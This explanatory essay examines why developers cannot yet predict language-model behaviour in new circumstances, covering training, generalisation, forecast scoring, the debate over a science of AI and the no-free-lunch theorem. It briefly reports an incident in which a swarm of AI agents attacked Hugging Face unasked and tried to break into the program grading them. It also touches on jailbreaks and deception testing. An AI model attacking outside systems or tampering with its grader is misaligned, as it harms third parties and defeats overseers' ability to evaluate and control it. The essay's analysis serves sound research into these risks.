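# Why AI developers cannot yet predict how their systems behave in new circumstances

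## How language models are made and what predicting their behaviour means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which carry out longer jobs, like writing software or operating a computer, with little supervision. Developers write a training procedure and choose what to run it on, but they don't write the rules by which the model picks its next piece of text, so they have to discover its behaviour, mostly by trying it out. How much of that behaviour anyone can predict, especially in untested situations, is an open question.

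### Pre-training

The core of the model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a large model can have a trillion weights. Training changes only the weights. It consists of repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how wrong the output is, and slightly adjusting the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, stresses that the patterns a network uses are discovered through this process, not written by programmers. In an image model, early layers may learn to detect edges, and deeper layers may combine edges into faces.

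In pre-training, the first phase of training, the developer trains the model only to predict the next token in a document from the text before it. A token is a short chunk of text, often just a few characters long, according to Anthropic's description of how it trains Claude. The developer chooses the design and size of the network, the documents and their order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an unusually open model, describes these choices. The model's developers collected 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, made a mix of about 6 trillion from it, and trained the model on up to 5.9 trillion. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, and after that on another 50 or 100 billion so that it could handle long inputs.

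The developer does not choose how the network gets good at predicting text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, the network needs some procedure for multiplying. To continue a story in which David wants the job that Linda has asked him to recommend her for, it needs some model of what David wants. The network has to learn both in training, because nobody supplies them. Often several procedures would fit the training text equally well, and the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others, determines which one the network learns.

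### Post-training

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents. Marks and colleagues note that developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by laying out the input as a conversation, for instance after fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, therefore slightly overstates the limits of a base model when it describes one as knowing a great deal but being able to do almost nothing with it on command. For a product, though, developers rely on post-training, which changes the weights again.

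Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case instructions paired with good responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual next steps: people compare pairs of answers, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, and in production they repeat this process many times. Developers choose the raters and the penalty, but training reinforces whatever raises the score, including anything the raters favour without meaning to.

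Developers don't need raters for tasks that a program can check. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an openly available coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks by reinforcement learning alone. For the 1,000 tasks that involved changing existing software, the reward was the fraction of requested checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the work broke anything that used to function. An agent that passed 3 of 12 checks would receive 0.25, but one that passed all 12 would receive nothing if one of a hundred older tests now failed. The agent saw no model solutions. The researchers compared its work before and after training on tasks it had newly learned to solve. Before training, it had tested only the cases its own code already handled, but afterwards it derived its tests from the written requirements.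 Training had produced a way of working that scored well under the rule the developers chose.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, eight in this case, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts did. If the score is simply pass or fail and all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing, because no attempt scored better than the others. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens in 66% of groups when the model succeeds on 5% of attempts. *What Broke & Why* describes reinforcement learning as "a sculptor, not a source" because it reshapes attempts that the model already makes. A good deal of what an assistant does therefore comes from pre-training, where the developer had the least control over the details.

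### When the task is new

Generalisation is how a model applies what it learned from its training examples to inputs it has not seen. Some new inputs resemble the training examples, but the harder case is distribution shift, where the inputs differ in kind from those the developer trained or tested the model on.

Training a coding agent to fix reported bugs may not make it better at other work on the same code, such as completing a half-written function, even though a person who can do the first would hardly find the second a new task. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested roughly this on seven public models that other teams had trained to fix bugs. They set the models three other kinds of task in Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in the standard bug-fixing benchmark, plus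 a set of programming puzzles. The extra training had raised one model, OpenHands LM 32B, from 7% to 37% on bug-fixing, but its score fell from 60% to 49% on completing half-written functions and from 47% to 14% on repairing a function from an error message. Across all 28 comparisons, 18 scores went down and ten went up. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, and the researchers ran the models without the tools they had trained with, so the type of task was not the only thing that changed. Still, the results show little sign of a general improvement in coding.

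A model's harness, the software that lets it open files and run commands, can affect its success rate more than training does. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on attempts from four harnesses, which raised its success rate by less than one percentage point on average. Switching harnesses changed the rate by up to seven points, from about 2% to about 9%. They found no clear gain on a fifth harness that was not used in training.

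Mehta and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model improved by 5 to 20 points on all six outside benchmarks they tried, including under two harnesses it had never trained with. Their result calls for some caution because their employer, Surge AI, sells this kind of training data, and the largest gain came from a benchmark of only 20 tasks. But their model was also far larger than the others and their tasks were different, so the results need not conflict. The gains from training carried over in one case and mostly did not in the other two, and each team found this out by training a model and measuring it. Some developers vary the training conditions so that fewer will be new to the model later. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes varying the harness during training so that the agent does not overfit to one.

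### Four things one might predict

"Predicting what a model will do" can mean at least four things, and developers are best at the one that is least informative about safety.

Average error measures how badly a model predicts the next token over a large body of text. Fitted formulas called scaling laws relate it to the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power. But a model can improve greatly at one task while its average error barely changes. For example, one token in 100,000 might be the answer to a multiplication. If a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to being certain of it, its error on those tokens falls from 4.6 to zero on the usual logarithmic scale, but its average error falls by only about 0.00005.

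Capability is what a model can do, or more precisely, what it would usually succeed at if it tried (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*). Propensity is what it *tends* to do, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts it. A model may know how to guide someone through making a bioweapon but refuse to do so. Average error does not show whether a model will refuse, because two assistants made from the same base model share most of their knowledge but can still differ completely in what they agree to do with it.

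Capability and propensity also differ in that more capability never hurts on a task, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but an overly cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. In the standard formula, the chance of success rises along an S-curve as ability exceeds difficulty. Their formula for propensity multiplies two S-curves, one rising at the lower edge of an acceptable band and one falling at the upper edge. They tested it on six families of models that they had deliberately pushed towards one extreme or the other. The propensity they measured on one set of questions predicted behaviour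 on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. However, they used easy multiple-choice questions to get a clean signal, and these are quite different from the work of an agent handling a company's files.

Predicting behaviour can also mean predicting the worst rare case, the most harmful thing a system will do over its whole period of use. If an assistant does something disastrous in one conversation in ten million, a test of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a hundred million conversations with customers will contain about ten disasters. Failures this rare would not noticeably change any average, whether of error, success or politeness.

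### What counts as a prediction

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability as the extent to which a predictor can anticipate a chosen indicator of a system's behaviour, such as success or safety, in a stated context of use. The predictor is typically separate from the system, and may be a person or a statistical model that has learned from past results. Its task is different from the system's. When a self-driving car has to drive home through fog, for example, the predictor only has to say whether the car will get there safely.

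Zhou and colleagues' main illustration compares six self-driving cars that all score 62.5% overall. One car's failures depend simply on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is, so the owners of either can check the conditions and decide whether to set off. Two of the others fail in no simple pattern of road or weather, which makes the same 62.5% much less useful. How predictable a system is therefore depends on what information the predictor has and how complicated a rule it can apply. Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected forecasting error that any predictor in a given class can reach. A perfectly predictable system can still perform badly, for example by sending every customer complaint to the wrong department.

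Predicting a system's behaviour does not require foreseeing each step. Anyone can predict that a chess master will beat a beginner, but hardly anyone can predict the moves, because that would require playing at the master's level. People can therefore hope to predict what systems more capable than themselves will achieve, but the usefulness of a prediction depends heavily on which outcomes it covers. For example, someone might correctly predict that an agent will finish a task without predicting that it will delete someone's files along the way.

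Predicting a system's behaviour and explaining it are different tasks, and one can be done without the other. After a delivery robot has lost a parcel, an engineer can usually reconstruct why, but Zhou and colleagues ask whether anyone could have known before it left. They also report a case where researchers trained a simple statistical model on the past successes and failures of GPT-3, an early language model, at reformatting data. Rejecting every job to which the statistical model gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, although the model contained no explanation of why GPT-3 failed. Such a predictor also learns from examples, so its predictions can be wrong on a new kind of job, just as the system's answers can.

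### How to score a forecast

Suppose a coding agent will break something on two of ten tasks, and three forecasters each estimate the probability of breakage for every task beforehand. The first knows that the agent breaks something 20% of the time and answers 0.2 for every task without looking at them. The second estimates each probability after looking at the tasks. The third divides each of the second's estimates by ten.

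| Forecaster | Two tasks with breakage | Eight tasks without | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 each | 80% | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Informed | 0.7, 0.4 | one 0.6, seven 0.1 | 80% | 0.94 | 0.088 |
| Informed, divided by ten | 0.07, 0.04 | one 0.06, seven 0.01 | 80% | 0.94 | 0.179 |

Accuracy here counts any figure above 0.5 as a forecast of breakage, and all three forecasters score the same on it. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher figure to a randomly chosen task with breakage than to a randomly chosen task without, with ties counting half. The informed forecaster ranks 15 of the 16 possible pairs correctly, and pure guessing scores 0.5 on average. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for breakage, 0 for none), so lower is better. The third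 forecaster ranks the tasks well, but its probabilities are so far off that its Brier score is worse than the lazy forecaster's.

When the outcome is a quantity, such as how often each of several models misbehaves, researchers often report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Like AUROC, it ignores how far the forecasts are from the true values. If four models misbehave 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of the time, forecasts of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% get a perfect 1, though each is ten times too high.

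A useful forecast has to beat the base rate, which is how often the outcome happens overall, and this can be surprisingly hard. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask forecasters whether a given round of fine-tuning will make a given kind of misbehaviour more common. It does so in about 22% of their test cases, so a forecaster who always says no is right 78% of the time. Forecasting a probability of 0.5 for every case gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, while forecasting 0.22 gives about 0.17. Randomness in the system also limits how good a score can get. If a system fails at random on 30% of its attempts at the same task, a forecaster who gives exactly 0.3 will average 0.21, and knowing more about the system won't improve that average.

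Zhou and colleagues report scores for predicting whether agents would succeed at simulated navigation tasks. Stating the overall success rate every time scored 0.248, stating each agent's own success rate scored 0.176, and adding the features of the particular task lowered the score to 0.148. They also report experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which ordinary people forecast whether an AI would get questions right. People lost trust in the AI when it failed at something they found easy, and trusted it too much after it succeeded at something they found hard. Their average score was about 0.25, the same as answering "fifty-fifty" every time.

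## The argument that a science of AI behaviour is missing

A bridge engineer doesn't have to test a new bridge under every possible arrangement of lorries, because the theory of structures covers arrangements that nobody has tried. Many of the people who build and study AI systems think they have nothing comparable. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training finds a model's behaviour, and designers do not write it.
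2. A model that does well on its training data and its tests could still behave in many different ways elsewhere.
3. Models in use keep meeting circumstances unlike their training and their tests.
4. Nobody has a tested theory that predicts what a model will do in those circumstances.

If all four are true, developers cannot give well-founded assurance about how their systems will behave in new circumstances. They may feel confident, and they may often be right, but they lack grounds that should persuade someone who doesn't already trust them.

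### Who makes the argument

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI developers, including his own company, do not understand how their systems work. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He quoted his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that developers set the conditions under which a model forms but cannot foresee its exact structure. Because nobody understands the mechanisms inside a model, Amodei argued, developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful actions that they never intended, and so they struggle to rule them out. His remedy was interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. He hoped it would become something like an MRI scan for AI, and said he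 would bet on this happening within five to ten years.

At that time Amodei thought that no unexpected behaviour was yet a major concern. By September 2026 he was more worried. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of models. The first is that AI systems now do more and more of the work of building their successors, and he fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this, and it had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the program grading them.

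The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a more cautious version of this argument. According to Computer Weekly, the report found that even developers often struggle to predict how a model will behave or what new abilities it will gain. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

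In *We have no science of safe AI*, a report for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Janků, Reddel and colleagues complain that current safety work is mostly reactive engineering. Developers fix problems as they appear, whereas a science would let them anticipate problems. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are much more hopeful. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn is on its way, but they admit that present understanding is primitive. Engineers still discover most training methods by trial and error, and theory plays little role in their daily work. The fourteen researchers work on that theory themselves, so they have no obvious reason to play down its achievements.

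*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), by computer scientists and lawyers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives the most exact version of the argument. It examines what makes a safety test informative about untested cases. In a car crash, the force on the vehicle equals its mass times its deceleration. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should therefore protect them in a similar crash at 30 km/h, because the deceleration and the force will be smaller. This means one crash test gives information about a range of speeds. Stanovsky and colleagues find no comparable theory for deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks behind today's leading AI systems. They conclude that regulators have no principled way to choose a representative set of tests, and that a human should approve the decisions of any AI system in high-risk use.

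These writers want different things to fill the gap. Amodei wants to see inside a finished model, Simon and colleagues want mathematics that describes the training process, and Stanovsky and colleagues want a causal account that connects tests to later use. Progress towards one of these goals might not address the other writers' concerns. For example, a perfect theory of how fast a network learns would not help a regulator decide whether a talking toy is safe for children.

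### How well the premises hold up

Hardly anyone disputes that training finds the behaviour, but the word "grown" understates how much developers control. They choose the data and the rewards, and they can deliberately change specific behaviours. They also surround the model with ordinary software. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that when a model hands part of a task to a specialised tool, it inherits the tool's reliability, provided it uses the tool properly. Similarly, a programmer can write a rule that stops an agent from deleting files without permission, and can predict exactly what that rule will do. Developers can therefore have some assurance about a system even when nobody can predict how the model inside it will behave.

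Researchers have proved some properties of models themselves, such as that tiny changes to an input will not change a small network's answer. But Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, finds that these methods are hard to apply to modern networks, or else need a precise statement of what counts as correct. "Never helps with anything dangerous" is not precise enough. Even precise properties can be impractical to prove. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of proving that a language model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input. This belongs to a family of problems, called NP-complete, that no known method solves efficiently in general.

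Good test results do not establish how a system will behave in other cases. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who writes six requests to check whether a chatbot toy refuses dangerous ones. By accident, all the requests that the toy should refuse contain the word "help", and none of the others do. A toy that had learned to refuse only requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still answer a child who asked it to "provide instructions for building a bomb". A seventh request could expose this rule, but many other wrong rules would fit all seven.

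Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave later. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from those that children really make, and the toy handles every one safely. The tester can then be 95% confident that the toy fails on fewer than about one in a thousand such requests, without any theory of how the model works. This inference holds only if later requests come from the same pool as the tested ones, so it no longer applies when children start asking about something new.

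How much this matters depends on how often circumstances really are new. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices can test it on a sample of its own invoices, so the problem is minor. But Janků and colleagues point out that the same general-purpose model can help to design an aircraft or test a drug, depending on the instructions, so a safety standard written for a single use does not fit it. Some users also deliberately look for unusual inputs, including jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Amodei notes that the only way to discover that a jailbreak exists is to find it. Random sampling gives no protection against people who choose their requests because the model mishandles them.

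It can also be hard to tell whether a circumstance is new. Nguyen observes that no generally reliable method exists for deciding when an input counts as unlike the training data. In the 2010s researchers found that they could make an image classifier confidently give the wrong answer by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Developers who want to use a system only in familiar circumstances therefore can't reliably tell which circumstances those are. Each new generation of models also has new abilities and new ways of failing, so knowledge about one generation may be out of date by the next.

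One objection to the last premise, that nobody has a theory to bridge the gap, is that nothabout a network is hidden from its developer, despite AI systems' reputation as black boxes. Simon and colleagues point out that a developer can record every weight, every step of training and every activation (a number the network computes while processing an input), and knows the exact rule by which each step changes the weights. Few other fast-moving sciences offer researchers this much access to what they study. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle, because a great many weights affect one another in nonlinear ways and are learned from data that nobody has managed to describe simply.

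Having a complete list of a model's weights is a good argument against the view that AI systems are unknowable in principle, but it does not by itself let a developer predict what the model will do. The developer can find out how the model responds to a particular input by running it, but only if they already have that input. Making true claims about inputs that nobody has thought of yet is harder, and requires a description much shorter than the network itself.

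Researchers disagree about whether such a description exists. Nguyen is doubtful, because people in a mature science can usually tell at what level to look for an answer, such as the cell or the molecule. When a network does something odd, researchers often can't tell whether to look at single units, whole layers, the training process or the data. Simon and colleagues expect three levels. They compare the mathematics of training to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. For now, a separate group of researchers works on each level, and there is little theory connecting them.

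### Steam engines, aeroplanes and alchemy

Even if the science is missing, developers may not need it yet. This was the subject of a well-known quarrel at the end of 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in a speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award at the field's main conference for work he had done ten years earlier. He granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but not for systems that affected health care and public debate. He described a team whose model training had collapsed because someone changed the way a piece of software rounded numbers.

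Yann LeCun, the founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory, replied within days that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had built telescopes before anyone had a proper theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before most of aerodynamics. He also thought demanding theory first was dangerous. Researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade despite good results, partly because they found the mathematics unsatisfying.

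LeCun turned out to be right about progress. The methods that Rahimi criticised went on to produce today's language models, and researchers would have lost a great deal by waiting for a theory. Simon and colleagues go further, using the same history to argue that the lack of a science is to be expected at this stage and that one will probably come. Steam engines led people to thermodynamics, which explained much more than engines, and aeroplanes led to an aerodynamic theory that improved later aircraft and helped to explain how birds fly.

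None of this shows that a technology is safe while people wait for its science. Steam boilers kept exploding and killing people throughout the 19th century. Engineers who lacked a full theory also had a useful way to test them. They could fill a boiler with water at well above its working pressure, and if it held, they had good reason to trust it at lower pressures for a while. The car crash allows the same kind of inference. Raising the pressure or the speed makes the test harder, so a boiler or car that passes a hard test can be expected to pass easier ones.

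Nobody has found such a direction for AI systems. Models that can do tasks people find hard may still fail at tasks people find easy, a pattern that Nguyen, following others, calls jagged intelligence. In 2024, for instance, users found that chatbots that could handle difficult mathematics insisted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Models have improved enormously since then, but a model that passes an examination in advanced mathematics still needs to be checked on comparing two decimals, as a person would not. The same goes for propensities. An assistant that refuses a hundred cunning requests for a weapon may still agree to a clumsy one that is worded differently.

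### Medicine

Medicine seems to offer a better precedent, because doctors routinely rely on treatments they do not fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Regulators approve a drug mainly because it did well in trials. Developers test AI systems too, often on a far larger scale, so by this precedent good test results should be enough for them as well.

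Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulated drugs sometimes have side effects that nobody can explain, but reply that trials still rest on the best causal theory available. For example, pharmacologists have reason to think that body weight affects how strongly a drug acts, so they may set the dose by weight. The same knowledge helps them choose which patients to include in the trial and judge which later patients the results apply to. Testers of language models have no comparable list of the features that matter.

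Aspirin is an awkward case for this reply, though.

 

Drug trials work largely because human bodies are alike and change slowly, and the drug itself stays the same. When doctors give a drug to a group that the trials left out, they have the same problem as AI developers in predicting what it will do. In the late 1950s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, although nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects.

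An AI developer is in a harder position than a drug company because it may replace the model within months, users keep finding new things to do with it, and some of them are trying to make it misbehave. The medical comparison therefore supports relying on careful trials for a fixed model with a well-defined job, such as reading one kind of X-ray. It gives much less support for relying on trials of a general agent, which will meet situations that no trial included.

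### Testing, releasing gradually and correcting

The most practical reply is that developers can manage without a theory if they test a system, release it gradually, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come close to this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anyone gave it real power. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They also want regulation and defences outside the model.

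This view has much in its favour. Trial and error produced most of the progress in AI over the past decade, while theory contributed comparatively little. Nguyen explains that the method suits AI so well because developers can train a system directly on the measure by which they judge it, whereas practical and ethical limits prevent doctors from experimenting so freely. Once developers have corrected a fault, they can send the correction to every copy of the model. They can also limit the damage from faults they haven't found, by restricting what the model can access and by having people or other programs monitor it. And a theory built without experience of real systems might well have described the wrong ones. Amodei compares studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models a "gold mine of insight".

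Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, but he doesn't think iteration at the present speed is enough. He wants developers to slow down and to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

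Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, calls this outlook the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz had written earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), that Anthropic's goal looks achievable if AI safety mainly requires competent people who care about it, but that prospects look grim for every developer if the problems go well beyond that.

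Iteration works when developers can see failures while they are still small, and when fixing one failure also fixes others like it. Both conditions can fail. Amodei compares testing a model for deception by watching its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is plainly unreliable. Janků and colleagues warn that current fixes often suppress a dangerous capability without removing it, so someone can restore it.

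Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. It did little economic damage, hurt nobody and alerted the whole industry, which is how iteration ought to work. Yet OpenAI's earlier testing had not prevented it, and Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet. METR, an independent evaluation group, agreed in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, a reason that will weaken as they improve.

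Testing and correcting is a reasonable substitute for a theory for most products, but not when the first serious failure might be too large to recover from. Nguyen argues that developers can make a system more capable by measuring and improving it, because they only need to find something that works. To keep it from doing serious harm, however, they need to know that it won't do certain things, even in conditions they haven't tried, and good benchmark scores don't show that.

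### What would count as having the science

Simon and colleagues want a theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics, to have seven properties. It should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from a basic description of training and eventually explains its own assumptions. It should be mathematical, and it should make predictions that simple, repeatable experiments can check. It should be comprehensive enough to describe the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights together, but without every detail, because a theory as complex as the network itself would be useless. It should also be intuitive and useful, and they hope its uses will include better tools for designing datasets and firmer foundations for safety work. Finally, it should be humble, meaning that its users should know where it stops working, as physicists do with their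 own theories.

Someone who has to decide whether to release a system could ask for something narrower, and four tests would go a long way:

- Researchers state their forecasts before they see the results.
- The forecasts succeed outside the range of cases used to build the theory.
- The theory comes with known limits, so that its users can tell when not to rely on it.
- It covers propensities as well as averages.

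Suppose a hospital wants to use an assistant with access to patients' records. A theory that passed all four tests would let the assistant's developer say, before any trial, that it will reveal a record to an impostor in 1 to 3 of every 1,000 attempts. The forecast would be accurate even in a hospital unlike those the researchers had studied. The developer could also say when the forecast would stop applying, for instance if the assistant started taking instructions from other AI agents.

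Nguyen's survey shows how far current theories are from predicting behaviour in new circumstances. Researchers rarely state forecasts in advance. They mostly explore, find something that works and explain it afterwards, and several explanations often fit the same result equally well. Forecasts that succeed outside the range of data they were fitted to are rarer still. Physicists can use gravity measured on Earth to explain the Moon's orbit, but most regularities in deep learning hold only in closely related settings. Researchers know, for example, that networks tend to forget old skills when trained on new data, and that language models repeat passages from their training text.

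Nguyen names two exceptions. The first is scaling laws, which have held over many orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate a large model's final error before training it. The second is a group of theories about what happens as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, which makes the mathematics much simpler. These theories help engineers choose the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Engineers can find a good value on a small model and use it on a large one.

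| | Forecasts in advance | Success outside the fitted range | Known limits | Propensities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Yes | Yes, for much larger models | In part: researchers are still revising the formulas | No |
| Infinite-width theories | Yes, for training settings | Yes, from small models to large | In part: they don't fully explain why they work at ordinary widths | No |
| Regularities such as forgetting and repeating training text | Often, but roughly | Only in closely related settings | Mostly unknown | A few |

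The gap in the last column may be the hardest to fill. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to describe mainly broad averages, and they place it furthest from the study of a model's personality and goals. They hope interpretability will connect the two, but say it is still largely qualitative and relies more on human judgement than on simple laws. Their theory could therefore achieve its aims and pass the tests of advance forecasts, wide range and known limits, but still not let developers predict whether an assistant would give a patient's record to an impostor.

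## Why training data do not settle what a model does in new cases

Good training and test results don't settle how a model will behave elsewhere, largely because a huge number of rules will usually fit all the examples developers collect, however many there are, but give different answers in other cases.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a spam filter receives ten yes-or-no facts about each email, such as whether it has an attachment and whether the sender is in the user's address book. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways. A rule labels every combination as spam or not spam, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. If a developer labels 200 of the combinations, that eliminates every rule that gets any of them wrong. The remaining rules can still treat each of the other 824 combinations either way, so there are 2⁸²⁴ of them, a number with 249 digits.

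For any unlabelled combination, exactly half of the remaining rules classify it as spam. The 200 labels alone therefore give no information about it, and neither would 1,000. Each new label halves the number of rules that fit, but those left are still evenly split on every other unlabelled combination. A developer who had labelled 1,023 combinations would have two rules left, one that classifies the last combination as spam and one that does not.

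Language models are much further from having complete data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and many real prompts are far longer.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s theorists turned this kind of counting into the no-free-lunch theorem. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. Whatever answer a method gives about an unlabelled email, half of the rules that fit the labels give the same answer.

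Scientists often choose between methods by holding back part of their data and seeing which method predicts it best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) illustrates the theorem, which he helped establish, with a scientist who instead chooses the method that predicts the held-back data worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does just as well, although Wolpert admits that it is hard to come up with actual problems on which this would happen.

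Predicting new cases is hard on average when every possible rule counts equally, because nearly all possible rules have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. At most one in 512 strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by ten digits or more. By contrast, when the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, the labels shrank too much to be plausibly random.

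The theorem therefore doesn't imply that learning is impossible, or that all methods are equally good in practice. It also doesn't explain why a trained model fails on unusual inputs. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish such failures from the existence of problems that a method can't learn.

The theorem does imply that data alone never justify a prediction. A learning method succeeds when its bias toward some rules over others suits the problems it is used on. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) makes a similar point: many standard methods need both data and a model that expresses a bias, and people can only expect them to do as well as possible given that model.

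Wolpert is suspicious of attempts to prove that simpler rules are better, because he thinks such attempts rely on a hidden assumption about which problems are likely. Goldblum and colleagues largely avoid this objection by arguing empirically that real data tend to be simple and that neural networks happen to be biased toward simple rules. This explains past success well, but it does not guarantee success in a new kind of case.

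### How a network chooses

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives a useful way to picture how a training method's inductive bias chooses among the fitting rules:

posterior ∝ prior × fit

The prior is how strongly the method favours a rule before training, the fit is how well the rule matches the data, and the posterior is the chance of ending up with that rule after training. Suppose two rules match all 200 of the spam filter's labels and differ only on one unlabelled combination. If one rule's prior is a thousand times the other's, its posterior will be too, because both rules fit the data equally well. Only examples on which the two rules disagree could change that ratio.

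*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured this prior in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules for answering them. The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it followed each time. They measured each rule's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers.

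A random network was much more likely to follow a particular simple rule than a particular complicated one. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a rule's probability, but there are also roughly twice as many rules at each extra bit, so a random network was about as likely to follow a fairly simple rule as a complicated one. Rules picked at random would nearly all have been complicated.

Mingard and colleagues next trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules that fit, and tested them on the other 64. The networks did well when the correct rule was simple and badly when it was very complicated. A learner that picked at random among the fitting rules did no better than chance. The researchers also weakened the networks' bias towards simple rules by starting training from more widely spread weights. The simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more likely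 than the average rule, but the networks generalised much worse when the correct rule was simple, because there were too many complicated rules for this preference to outweigh.

Multiplying the measured prior by the fit gave a good forecast of how complex the rules learned by trained networks would be. This is a prediction about unseen cases, but only for networks with 128 possible inputs. The researchers found similar patterns with photographs and handwritten digits but could not do the full calculation. *Nature Communications* published the work in January 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

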